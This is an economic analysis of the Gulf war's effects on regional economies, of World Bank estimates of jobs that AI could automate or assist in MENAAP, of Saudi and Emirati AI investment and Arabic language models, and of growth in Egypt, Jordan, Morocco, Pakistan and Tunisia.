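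Saudi Arabia is still running a deficit despite higher oil revenue because it has kept spending on development and on coping with the war. Gatti defended this at the annual meetings in Bangkok in October, saying the kingdom had ample room in its budget to soften the shock and was already using it very effectively.

### Gatti's case for diversification

Gatti argued in an interview with Asharq Al-Awsat that having several export routes makes Gulf economies more resilient to trade disruptions. The newspaper's summary adds that the closure of the strait has shown that diversifying the sources of growth is just as important. The IMF's forecast of 7.9% growth for Saudi Arabia in 2027 also rests on the country having several export routes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Diversified Oil Export Routes Pave the Way for Strong Saudi Economic Recovery* (2026).

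The comparison between Saudi Arabia and Qatar suggests that export routes and the mix of industries both affect the size of the loss, but routes have mattered more in this war. Oil and gas output falls by about 56% in the rough calculation for Qatar and by 21.8% in the Saudi government's forecast for its own country. If Qatar had been able to keep exporting as well as Saudi Arabia, it would have lost about 8% of GDP instead of 20%. If it had Saudi Arabia's mix of industries, in which oil is just over a quarter of the economy, but still had no way around the strait, it would have lost about 15%.

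A long fall in the oil price would reverse that ranking, because extra pipelines are little use when oil is cheap, while a country with other industries still has something to sell. But some of the industries that Gulf states have chosen are vulnerable to war. Airlines, hotels and conferences need safe skies, and foreign investors can go elsewhere. The Gulf's investment in AI, part of the same effort to diversify, depends on buildings and power supplies that missiles can reach. The Saudi government still expects the non-oil economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026, despite the closure of the strait and the attacks on its airports.

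## How many jobs AI could automate or assist

The World Bank estimates that AI could automate fewer than 10% of jobs and assist 13% to 20% in the short term, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), an article from the Tunisian newspaper La Presse. The Bank also warned that the gains spread unevenly across income and skill levels.

Fewer than 100 of every 1,000 workers in the region have jobs that AI could largely take over, and 130 to 200 have jobs in which it could help them. At least 700 have jobs that generative AI hardly affects.

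The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the same kind of estimate by country income group. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) puts the share of jobs that AI could assist in rich countries at 18.7%.

| Out of 1,000 workers | AI could automate the job | AI could assist the worker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENAAP | Fewer than 100 | 130 to 200 | At least 700 |
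| Low- and middle-income countries | 45 | 162 | 793 |
| High-income countries | 142 | 187 | 671 |

The global figures cover existing jobs only, and the regional ones probably do too. They leave out any jobs that AI might create.

The range of 13% to 20% for jobs that AI could assist most likely spans countries at different income levels. The exposure data in the *World Development Report* come from *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint paper by the World Bank and the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). In the poorest countries, about 15% of jobs are exposed to AI. AI could automate less than 3% of all jobs there, which leaves a little over 12% that it could assist, close to the bottom of the regional range. The top of the range is slightly above the average for rich countries. Differences in method are a less likely explanation because they usually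 change such estimates by much more than seven percentage points.

### How task scores become a share of jobs

The calculation starts with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. In 2025 the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, scored how feasible it would be for generative AI to automate each one, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and ratings by AI models.

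The next step combines the scores for each occupation into two numbers. If an occupation has *n* tasks with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, these are the average score *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how far the scores spread around the average:

*μ* = (*s*₁ + ... + *s*ₙ) / *n*

*σ* = √( ((*s*₁ - *μ*)² + ... + (*s*ₙ - *μ*)²) / *n* )

For example, an accounts clerk might have five tasks, with made-up scores between 0 and 1: entering invoices (0.8), matching payments to invoices (0.7), writing payment reminders (0.8), preparing monthly statements (0.7) and settling disputes with suppliers by phone (0.5). The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.11. AI could do most of the job, and no task is far beyond what it can do.

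A shop assistant might have scores of 0.1 for stocking shelves, 0.2 for greeting customers, 0.3 for taking payments, 0.6 for answering questions about products and 0.7 for tracking stock. The average is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.23. AI could help with the last two tasks, but the shop would still need someone to do the other three.

The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels, which Gmyrek and colleagues call gradients. Occupations in gradient 4 have the highest average scores with little spread, as the clerk's do, while those in gradient 1 have low averages and a wide spread. Gradients 3 and 4 count as open to automation, and gradients 1 and 2 as open to augmentation. Occupations with little or no exposure fall into two further categories.

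The last step weights the occupations by employment:

automation share = workers in gradients 3 and 4 / all workers

If 50 of a country's 1,000 workers are in gradients 3 and 4 (35 clerks and 15 professionals), its automation share is 5%. The augmentation share is the same calculation for gradients 1 and 2.

There is some evidence that the spread of scores matters in practice. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of US online job data that found demand for workers fell where AI could do more of their tasks on average, but rose where exposure varied more from task to task.

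The same method gives a rough idea of how far below 10% the region's automation share is. The GCC countries employ about one in seven of the region's workers. If the share were 14.2% in those countries, as in rich countries, and 4.5% in the rest of the region, as in developing countries, the regional share would be about 6%. 14.2% is probably a little high for the Gulf, where many migrants work as builders, drivers and domestic workers.

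Giving each of the 21 members equal weight produces about 7% instead. The joint paper's global figures, about 8% for automation and 17% for augmentation, are close to what equal weighting of countries would give, so they may describe a typical country more than a typical worker.

### Who has the most exposed jobs

Clerical workers are the most exposed to automation, followed by some professionals. By industry, the most exposed jobs are in information technology, finance and business services, which employ relatively few people in developing countries. AI could assist a wider range of workers, including managers, technicians, sales staff and service workers.

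Women are more exposed to automation than men because more of them do office work. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10% of working women and 6% of working men have jobs that AI could automate. In high-income countries, the shares are 17% and 11%.

In this region, however, most of the workers at risk are probably men, because so few women have jobs. If about 70% of men and 20% of women are in the labour force, women make up roughly 220 of every 1,000 workers. At the upper-middle-income rates, 22 of those women and 47 of the 780 men would have jobs that AI could automate. Losing a job could still hurt women more, because they have fewer other jobs to move to.

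Young workers are also more exposed to automation. In upper-middle-income countries, AI could automate the jobs of 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. The share of workers whose jobs AI could assist varies much less by sex and age.

Education makes the largest difference. In low-income countries, 32.5% of college graduates have jobs that AI could automate or assist, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. So a graduate in Yemen may have almost as much exposure as one in Qatar, although far fewer Yemenis are graduates. The World Bank therefore considers parts of MENAAP especially vulnerable. Youth unemployment exceeds 25% to 30% in some of its countries, and many of the unemployed are educated people looking for their first job.

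### Why the automation share is low

Manual and informal work, which is very common in poorer countries, keeps the share of jobs that AI could automate low. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. They mostly farm, sell goods, or cook and serve food.

Such work reduces the share of jobs that AI could assist much less than the share it could automate, because many shopkeepers and drivers are counted as having jobs that AI could assist. The share of jobs that AI could automate is about three times as high in rich countries as in developing countries, but the share it could assist is only 2.5 percentage points higher.

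That near-equality is misleading because the estimate counts every assistable job the same, no matter how much the worker would gain. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, many of these jobs are driving jobs. A route-planning app might save a taxi driver some fuel, while an engineer might use AI to finish a design in half the time.

### How much the estimates depend on the method

The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and about 40% worldwide, according to The National (2026). The joint paper's global shares for automation and augmentation add up to about 25%. Much of the gap exists because the IMF counts any job that AI will affect, while the joint paper leaves out occupations with only minimal exposure to generative AI.

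In March 2025, L'Économiste Maghrébin's *Rapport de la BM IA impacts divergents sur le travail* reported a World Bank estimate that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones were open to replacement. The current figures are 14.2% and less than 3%. AI improved between the two estimates, but the ILO also changed its categories. The older version left many occupations in a group between automation and augmentation that researchers called the "big unknown". The ILO now uses gradients to sort these occupations, so the increase doesn't measure technical progress alone.

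The World Bank compared six exposure measures from three research teams and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.91 between them. This supports the ranking of occupations by exposure. It is much weaker evidence for the estimated shares of jobs that AI could automate or assist, because two measures can rank occupations identically and still use different thresholds for "automatable".

Another problem is that the tasks come from Poland. An accountant in Warsaw may spend the day analysing budgets, while one in Karachi may copy figures from paper receipts. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries to check for such differences. They found that workers in developing countries do considerably less analytical work, even in highly exposed occupations, and concluded that standard measures overstate AI's effect in those countries.

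Their evidence for this is indirect. The surveys in poorer countries asked different questions from those in richer ones, so the researchers inferred what people did at work from how they used computers. The surveys in poorer countries also covered only cities. The result's direction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The paper covers 135 countries but has detailed occupational surveys for only 50 of them. For each of the others, it uses averages from a country with a similar income, internet use, population and mix of jobs. These matches would be less reliable where war has destroyed some kinds of work and left others, and several countries in the region are at war.

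### Which AI systems the scores assume

The scores are from 2025, and Gmyrek and colleagues had assembled their paper's data and code by that December. The scores therefore mostly reflect assessments by workers, experts and models of what the AI tools of early 2025 could do. At that time, most people knew generative AI as a chatbot that answered one request at a time.

As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long series of steps on their own. An agent can open a supplier's website, compare the delivery date with the order, update the stock records and write to the customer. A chatbot could help with each step, but a person had to move the information from one step to the next.

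AI agents could turn jobs that AI assists into jobs that it automates. Suppose a purchasing officer has scores of 0.7 for comparing quotes, 0.7 for writing orders, 0.2 for chasing deliveries, 0.3 for updating records and 0.3 for negotiating. The average is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the job looks like one that AI could assist. If agents raise the scores for deliveries and records to 0.7, the average rises to 0.62 and the standard deviation falls to 0.16. Only negotiation would still clearly need the officer, and one person could negotiate for several colleagues.

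If a quarter of the jobs that AI could assist in developing countries became automatable instead, the number open to automation would rise from 45 to about 85 per 1,000 workers, and the number AI could assist would fall from 162 to about 122. The same shift would raise a regional automation share of 6% or 7% to about 10% or slightly more. The Bank's "fewer than 10%" is therefore a reasonable estimate for the AI tools on which the scores are based, but it is less certain for agents.

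Agents would make little difference to the 700 or more workers whose jobs are mostly physical. AI's effect on them depends mainly on whether cheap and capable robots extend it to manual tasks. The Bank treats this as one of the main uncertainties about AI's effects over the next decade.

What agents can do also matters less if few firms use them. In 2026, the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, 10% of these firms used agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% in the United States. Jordan was the only MENAAP country in the survey.

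### Why disruption may come before the gains

The joint paper's main warning, which the ILO gave when it announced the paper, is that disruption in developing economies may arrive faster than productivity gains. Most office workers are already online, but many of the people AI could assist are not.

In Mali, for example, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only about one in ten workers in those jobs has internet access. So only 1.2% of all workers have an exposed job and could make practical use of AI. Shop assistants are about as common in Guinea-Bissau as in Poland, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all of those in Poland.

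These are extreme cases. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, Gmyrek and colleagues count about 442 million jobs that AI could assist, of which 67 million, or 15%, lack internet access. If the same share applied in MENAAP, the number of workers AI could assist would fall from 130–200 per 1,000 to about 110–170. The drop would be larger in Afghanistan or Yemen and close to zero in the Gulf.

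The paper measures internet access by people's connections at home or their personal use of devices. This is a good guide to whether a self-employed trader could use AI, but a poor guide to whether a bank will automate its back office, since the bank has its own connection. Low wages may slow automation because employers have less to gain from replacing poorly paid clerks, especially if they would first have to digitise their records.

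High-income and low-income countries differ much more in their use of AI than in their exposure to it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. According to NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026), technology professionals tend to adopt generative AI first and other occupations follow, but this process has barely begun in low-income countries. Slow adoption delays both the job losses and the gains, so it doesn't by itself show that the losses will come first.

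### What hiring data and public opinion show

The best evidence on how AI has affected jobs comes from outside the Middle East and North Africa. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in white-collar occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where it can readily replace workers, according to the World Bank. Hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at local firms. In China, postings fell most for entry-level jobs and for highly educated workers.

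In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones, according to a study that Gmyrek and colleagues cite. The study controlled for conditions at each firm, so a general slump in hiring is a less likely explanation.

These results fit the prediction that AI affects young office workers first, but they do not show that exposure to AI leads to mass unemployment. Online listings cover mainly formal jobs, and a firm that advertises fewer posts may keep all its current staff. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT displaced far fewer jobs in developing countries than in rich ones.

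If the same pattern holds in MENAAP, the early signs would be fewer openings for graduates, with little change in total employment. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would probably see these signs first, because they sell office services to foreign customers. Unemployment figures would not include graduates who gave up looking for work.

In an October 2026 survey, 66% of respondents in the region expected AI to create more quality jobs than it destroys. The exposure estimates can't confirm or refute this, because they leave out new jobs. So far, though, most jobs that require AI skills are elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, such skills appeared in online job postings more than five times as often in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of the AI jobs in developing countries in 2024. A clerk who loses a job to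 AI would need a lot of retraining for any of these occupations.

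## Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates: building AI and using it

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the region's only countries in the world's top 25 for both AI model development and high-performance computing, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Both governments want to sell AI technology as well as buy it. The World Bank found that even the region's rich economies use AI less than expected for their incomes. Use has spread across many occupations mainly in the UAE, while Saudi workers have been slower to take it up.

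### How researchers rank countries on models and computing

Researchers often compare countries' model development by counting notable models, such as those that set a record on a test, attract many citations or gain many users. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 40 notable models released by American organisations in 2024, 15 by Chinese ones and three by European ones. Since most countries have none, one or two models can put a country in the top 25.

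The TOP500 is the best-known list for high-performance computing. Twice a year it ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a very large set of linear equations. Countries can be ranked by adding up their machines. Entry is voluntary, and many large AI data centres don't appear. The list also includes computers used for work other than AI. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, for example, uses its supercomputers to map underground rock from seismic readings.

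If the Bank's rankings use counts like these, a place in the top 25 is a fairly low bar for models and only a rough guide to computing for AI. It is also a poor measure of how far a country trails the leaders. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, Alexander (2026) considers American and Chinese companies well ahead in many ways but argues that the Gulf states play a larger part than talk of a two-country race suggests.

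Saudi Arabia does better on private AI investment. The World Bank places it among the world's top ten countries, according to the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) statement *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). Private investment is an odd measure for Saudi Arabia, because the state owns the country's main AI company.

### The companies and data centres

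In 2017 the UAE published a national AI strategy and appointed the world's first minister for AI. Saudi Arabia set up a data and AI authority in 2019. In each country, a few state-backed organisations now run most of the AI work.

| Organisation | Country | Who is behind it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed it in 2018 | Models, applications and data centres |
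| MGX | UAE | G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund | Invests in AI and aims for a $100 billion portfolio |
| Khazna | UAE | G42 and MGX | Operates most of the UAE's data centres |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | UAE | Abu Dhabi's government | Develops the Falcon models |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 | Data centres and the Arabic model ALLaM |

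The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw. According to Alexander, the six Gulf states had about one gigawatt (GW) installed or under construction at the end of 2024, with the UAE and Saudi Arabia each accounting for about 40%. Most of that capacity served ordinary cloud computing, such as storing files and running websites.

The plans have since grown much larger. Abu Dhabi announced a 5 GW campus in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. G42 and American partners will lead a series of separately owned data centres there. One is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW site for the consortium that OpenAI helped to start. Its first 200 megawatts (MW) are due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030. That is nearly five times the whole country's capacity at the end of 2024.

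The full Abu Dhabi campus would add about a quarter to the AI computing capacity that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. By an estimate Alexander cites, the United States then had about 15 GW, three-quarters of the world total. Running nonstop, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a quarter of what the UAE generates. But only the first 200 MW, 4% of the campus, was due to be finished in 2026, and other countries are also building quickly.

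### Chips and models

Neither country makes advanced AI chips, and the American companies that design most of them need their government's permission to export them to the Gulf. When HUMAIN launched, Nvidia agreed to supply it with a first batch of 18,000 chips, subject to US licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed both G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A later American government could refuse further licences, so the size of both programmes depends partly on US export decisions.

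The Gulf's best-known models are from TII, which released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. The numbers in the names are the models' parameters (values adjusted during training) in billions. TII has since concentrated on smaller models that cost less to run. The largest Arabic Falcon model it released in January 2026 has 34 billion parameters, as does the version of ALLaM that HUMAIN put into a chat app in August 2025.

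Some of these models started from foreign ones. Saudi researchers made several early versions of ALLaM by further training Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, on Arabic text. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting existing models is a sensible way to save money, and "building" AI in the Gulf often includes it.

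### What the war has done to the programme

Iran has attacked US-operated data centres in the region in retaliation for the war, according to Alexander. American partners help the Gulf states get chips, but they also give Iran a reason to strike the data centres.

The claim that the war causes delays and extra costs rests more on inference. The Abu Dhabi campus will be in an industrial zone on the Persian Gulf coast, and ships can reach the port there only through the Strait of Hormuz. Chips are light and valuable enough to send by air. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment usually travel by sea, so builders would have to land them at Fujairah, outside the strait, and truck them across the country. That would be slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't stop construction.

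Alexander estimates that one gigawatt costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost $2 billion to $4 billion, and the whole campus $50 billion to $100 billion. If freight, insurance and protection against drones added 10%, the first phase would cost $200 million to $400 million more, which Abu Dhabi could easily afford.

Investors' caution could cost more. If lenders and shareholders wanted a return of 10% a year instead of 8% because a missile might hit the site, a $15 billion data centre would have to earn them an extra $300 million a year. Customers may also want a second copy of their systems in another country, which would make them willing to pay less for the first.

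Money is a smaller problem for these two countries than for Qatar or Kuwait. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, and they receive cash from dividends and maturing investments even when state budgets are weak. Saudi oil revenue has risen during the war. Gokulan reports in *UAE economy poised for ‘counterattack’ with 9.5% growth forecast in 2027* that the World Bank expects the UAE's economy to grow by 9.5% in 2027, mostly by recovering from disruption.

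The funds can also invest in data centres abroad, as they were already doing before the war. In October 2025 MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 GW of capacity, as much as Abu Dhabi plans for its campus. MGX has also pledged tens of billions of dollars to American data centres. These data centres are out of range of Iranian missiles and may earn good returns, but they don't create an AI industry at home.

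Alexander expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI despite the war. He finished the original paper in late February, just before the fighting started, and published it with an added assessment of the war in April, the month of the ceasefire. The fighting has escalated since then. The Gulf still has the capital and political commitment he lists among its advantages, but his case for it as a safe place between Europe and Asia is weaker.

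### Why Arabic is hard for AI models

Speakers at the Bank's November event said that about 6% of the world's people speak Arabic but the language accounts for only 0.7% of web addresses, according to EconoTimes. Web addresses are an imperfect measure of Arabic text, because one address can hold a single page or a whole newspaper archive, and much everyday Arabic is in private messages and apps, where AI developers can't collect it.

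A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous collection of documents. With less Arabic text to learn from, each word, idiom and local fact appears fewer times, and the model makes more mistakes with the rare ones. It might answer a question in Arabic about photosynthesis well, because it can use what it learned from English, but get Saudi inheritance rules wrong.

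The Arabic training data for Jais, an Arabic and English model that G42 helped release in August 2023, came to about 72 billion tokens, about a quarter of them machine-translated from English. The developers trained on this data 1.6 times over to get more out of it, for a total of 116 billion tokens, half as many as they used in English. Translating English text adds Arabic vocabulary and grammar but little information about places such as Riyadh.

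Arabic spelling and grammar add to the difficulty. Everyday writing leaves out short vowels, so the same three letters, *k-t-b*, can mean "he wrote", "it was written" or "books", depending on the context. A single Arabic word can also be a whole sentence, such as *wa-sa-yaktubūnahā*, "and they will write it". Systems designed mainly for English tend to split such words into many tokens. Since AI companies usually charge by the token, the same request can cost more in Arabic.

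Dialects divide the scarce Arabic text further. Newspapers, laws and schoolbooks use Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home. The word for "now" is *al-ān* in the standard language, *dilwa'ti* in Egypt, *halla'* in Syria, *alḥīn* in much of the Gulf and *daba* in Morocco. People often spell their dialect as they please, and some write it in Latin letters. A model trained mostly on newspapers can draft a ministry's letter but may misunderstand a customer who phones a bank to complain.

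### How well Gulf models do in Arabic

ArabicMMLU, a 2024 test of AI models, has more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school exams in Arab countries. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 72.5% correctly. The best model designed for Arabic, a 30-billion-parameter version of Jais, answered 62.3% correctly. OpenAI had not designed GPT-4 especially for Arabic, but the model's greater general ability more than made up for that.

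Gulf models have improved since then. TII reported in January 2026 that its 34-billion-parameter Arabic Falcon scored about 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests, and beat Meta's Llama 3.3, which is about twice the size. A smaller model that performs as well needs fewer chips, which matters to a hospital or ministry that wants to keep its data on its own computers.

This result is good evidence that training on Arabic makes a small model better at Arabic, but much weaker evidence that Gulf models match the best foreign ones. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and the strongest American systems are now several generations newer. Exams in standard Arabic also don't measure how well a model understands a Gulf dialect over a bad phone line, which is where a local developer would have the most to offer.

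### Why rich economies use AI less than expected

AI use in middle-income countries is about a quarter of that in high-income ones, according to NL4WorldBank. To find out whether a country uses more or less than its income predicts, economists fit a line through data for many countries. In a common version,

log *u* = *a* + *b* × log *y* + *e*

where *u* is AI use per person, *y* is GDP per person, and *a* and *b* describe the line. The remainder, *e*, is the part of a country's use that income doesn't explain. If the line predicts that 30% of people in a country use AI and only 20% do, *e* is negative. EconoTimes reports that use in even the region's wealthy economies is below what income predicts.

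AI use in the UAE seems to have spread from mainly technology professionals to teachers, accountants and sales staff as well. In the rest of the Gulf, it is probably still concentrated among specialists.

Gulf incomes can make the comparison with other countries misleading. GDP per person is high partly because of oil and gas, which employ few people, while migrants do a lot of manual work. Suppose that half of office workers and a tenth of other workers use AI in both of two countries. If 70% of workers have office jobs in the first country and 30% do in the second, 38% of all workers would use AI in the first and 22% in the second.

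The mix of jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the UAE also relies on migrant workers and AI is still widely used there. Language may account for some of the difference. Most UAE residents are foreigners and English is the usual language of business, so AI's weakness in Arabic matters less than in a Saudi government office. The UAE has also offered residency to attract AI talent and created a federal AI authority, according to Middle East AI News' *World Bank report refers to UAE’s AI progress*.

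The UAE's exact rank is less clear. Middle East AI News reports that the Bank's *World Development Report* puts the country in the world's top 20 for ChatGPT use per internet user, while Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, places it in the top ten, citing the same report. Either rank would show widespread use, but counts of ChatGPT users leave out people who use other AI products at work.

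Saudi Arabia seems to have the basic conditions for using AI. It scores 0.58 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, compared with 0.48 for Jordan, according to the Economic Research Forum, a Cairo-based network of economists. The index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. Even where all of these are in place, a firm can still use AI very little if its records are disorganised or its managers see no reason to change how people work.

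Many Gulf organisations are still testing AI. MEED's *AI could unlock $1tn for Mena by 2030* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum and Bain report that found a wide gap between the region's AI ambitions and its adoption, with banks, energy companies and government bodies in the Gulf running pilots. A tool that works in a pilot at one office will raise productivity across an economy only if thousands of offices change their routines.

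### Building capacity or spreading use

The best argument for building AI is that it would give Gulf governments bargaining power. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that if they can offer both cheap oil and cheap large-scale computing, other countries will depend on them for two things they badly need. The closure of the strait adds another reason to build. A data centre uses gas or sunlight to produce a service it can export by cable, so its owner can keep selling when tankers cannot leave, provided the cables and the building survive.

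Cheap electricity reduces the cost of a data centre only slightly. A 1 GW data centre running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $440 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the price would save $220 million a year. But if the site costs $10 billion to $20 billion and its equipment lasts five years, the owner also has to recover $2 billion to $4 billion a year. The saving is then only 5% to 9% of the combined annual cost, and a modest rise in the return that investors demand could cancel it. The Gulf's stronger advantages are that it has plenty of capital and can approve and connect a large site quickly.

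The best argument for adoption is that far more of the economy stands to benefit. According to the World Bank, AI made up about 1% of Saudi Arabia's digital economy in 2023, and the digital economy made up about 15% of GDP, so AI accounted for about 0.15% of GDP. If the AI industry grew to ten times that share, it would add about 1.4% of GDP. Nearly three-quarters of the Saudi economy is outside oil, and a 2% productivity gain there would add slightly more without new data centres.

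The World Bank argues that developing countries don't need all-purpose models that cost a trillion dollars, but that they do have to adapt the tools they import to their own languages, institutions and data. It also advises governments to keep their systems compatible with several suppliers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can afford to do more than most countries, but they also have to adapt the tools they import.

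A government can order a data centre with one contract, but getting AI into ordinary work is harder because it depends on decisions by thousands of managers, many of whom employ low-paid migrants and gain little by replacing them. Alexander sees an opportunity for AI to help Gulf economies rely less on low-skilled foreign labour. He also warns that depending on a few senior officials can lead to unproductive projects and sudden policy changes, a risk that grows with the size of each project.

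The next dollar of public money looks better spent on using AI than on building it, especially during a war. Trained staff and well-kept records are less exposed to missiles than a $15 billion building, and they remain useful whichever company has the best model. The main exception is building Arabic models. Foreign companies have less reason to collect Gulf dialects or local court rulings, and a good Arabic model would make AI more useful to Saudi offices and give the Gulf something to export. Developing one costs far less than a gigawatt of computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, expects the two countries to pull ahead of the rest of the region, but it considers forecasts of AI's economic gains there speculative. The large data centres should therefore have to attract paying customers, like any other commercial investment.

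## Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia: skills, exports and emigration

According to La Presse, the World Bank groups Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia together because all five are middle-income countries with technical talent and growing digital sectors but large gaps in AI readiness. They don't build large models on the scale of Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but they are better prepared to use AI than Yemen or Afghanistan. Many of their engineers work abroad or for foreign customers, and local firms use little AI.

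Weak businesses account for much of the readiness gap. Across MENAAP, 16% of firms introduced a new product or service in the past three years, compared with 29% in other developing economies. About 24% invested in physical capital, compared with 37% elsewhere, and fewer than one in five formally train their workers, compared with 30%. A firm often has to buy equipment, train staff and change how it works before AI raises its output, so firms that rarely do these things will probably be slow to benefit.

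The Bank partly blames state-owned companies, which produce 20% to 50% of value added in the region. They weaken competition, so private firms have less reason to innovate. In the region's middle-income economies, 49% of firms also call corruption and political instability major constraints.

The growth figures below come from the World Bank's *GEP Jan 2026 Regional Highlights MENA* (2026), so they predate the war. The Egypt and Pakistan figures cover fiscal years ending in June.

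| Country | Growth in 2025 | January forecast for 2026 | Position on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.4% | 4.3% | Wants to become a regional AI hub |
| Jordan | 2.7% | 2.8% | Scores 0.48 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index (Saudi Arabia scores 0.58) |
| Morocco | 5.0% | 4.4% | High-tech goods are about 5% of manufactured exports |
| Pakistan | 3.0% | 3.0% | Sold about $3.8 billion of software and IT services abroad in the year to June 2025 |
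| Tunisia | 2.6% | 2.5% | High-tech goods are more than 7% of manufactured exports |

### Why the growth forecast rose during a war

In January the Bank expected the developing oil importers to grow by 3.9% in 2026, and by October it had raised that forecast to 4.3%. The Jerusalem Post reports 3.9% as the group's growth in 2025. The figure could be right for both years, because the January country figures, weighted by the size of each economy, average about 3.8% in each.

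The upgrade must come mostly from Egypt, Pakistan or both, since together they produce about three-quarters of the group's output. Morocco produces about a sixth, and its October forecast of 4.4% is the same as January's, according to Hespress (2026), a Moroccan news site. If the forecasts for Jordan and Tunisia didn't change either, the growth forecast for Egypt and Pakistan combined would have to be about half a percentage point higher than in January.

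Egypt's economy was doing well before the war. In April the Bank kept its growth forecast for the fiscal year at 4.3%, citing a stronger-than-expected first half, according to Fast Company Middle East's *World Bank holds Egypt growth outlook steady as inflation eases gradually* (2026). Consumer spending and private investment supported growth. Eight of that year's twelve months came before the war, so the figure is weak evidence of how Egypt copes with a long one. Growth in the year to June 2027, which the Bank forecast at 4.8% in January, will be a better test.

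Morocco also entered 2026 with strong growth, thanks to good rains, public investment in infrastructure, resilient tourism and strong exports. The Bank raised its 2026 growth forecast by 0.2 percentage points between April and October. It still expects growth to slow from 4.9% in 2025 to 4.4% in 2026 and 4.0% in 2027, as the boost from earlier harvests fades and energy costs more.

Other forecasters also expect Morocco's economy to keep growing. The IMF expects growth of 4.5% in 2026 (Boechat, *Morocco's Economy*, 2026), and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) expects 4.8% (Bladi.net, *Le Maroc résiste là où sa région décroche*, 2026). The EBRD also forecasts that the southern and eastern Mediterranean will shrink by 0.7%, which seems to contradict the Bank's forecast of 4.3% growth for the oil importers. The forecasts probably differ because the EBRD's average includes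 Iraq, where the slump is deep enough to outweigh growth in the other countries.

Another, less encouraging reason growth has held up is that real GDP leaves out much of the direct cost of expensive oil. If Morocco imports the same amount of diesel at a higher price, its farms and factories can produce as much as before, but the country has to send more money abroad.

### Fuel, remittances and tourism

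The higher import bill appears in the current account, which records what a country earns from and pays to the rest of the world. The Bank expects Morocco's deficit to widen from 2.1% of GDP in 2025 to 3.6% in 2026. That increase is about a third as large as the year's economic growth, although more expensive fuel may not explain all of it. The IMF forecasts nearly the same growth for Morocco but a deficit of 4.9%, which would require considerably more foreign money.

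Jordan and Morocco export fertilizer, which the war has made more expensive. The World Bank's *GEP Jun 2026 Regional Highlights MNA* (2026) describes this as partly offsetting their higher import prices and lower remittances (money that workers abroad send home). But Moroccan fertilizer plants import sulphur and ammonia, partly from the Gulf, so they don't keep all the extra revenue.

A fall in remittances from the Gulf would hurt Egypt and Pakistan more than Morocco. Most Moroccan emigrants live in Europe, and the EBRD says their remittances help support Morocco's growth. *Brain Drain* (Abdul Hamid, 2026) cites official figures showing that 63% of Egyptian emigrants live in Arab countries.

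As a rough illustration, if remittances equal 9% of a country's GDP and half of them come from the Gulf, a 20% fall in Gulf transfers would reduce household income by 0.9% of GDP. A fall that large looks unlikely unless the war gets worse, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose economies the Bank expects to shrink by only about 2%, employ far more Egyptians and Pakistanis than Qatar or Kuwait.

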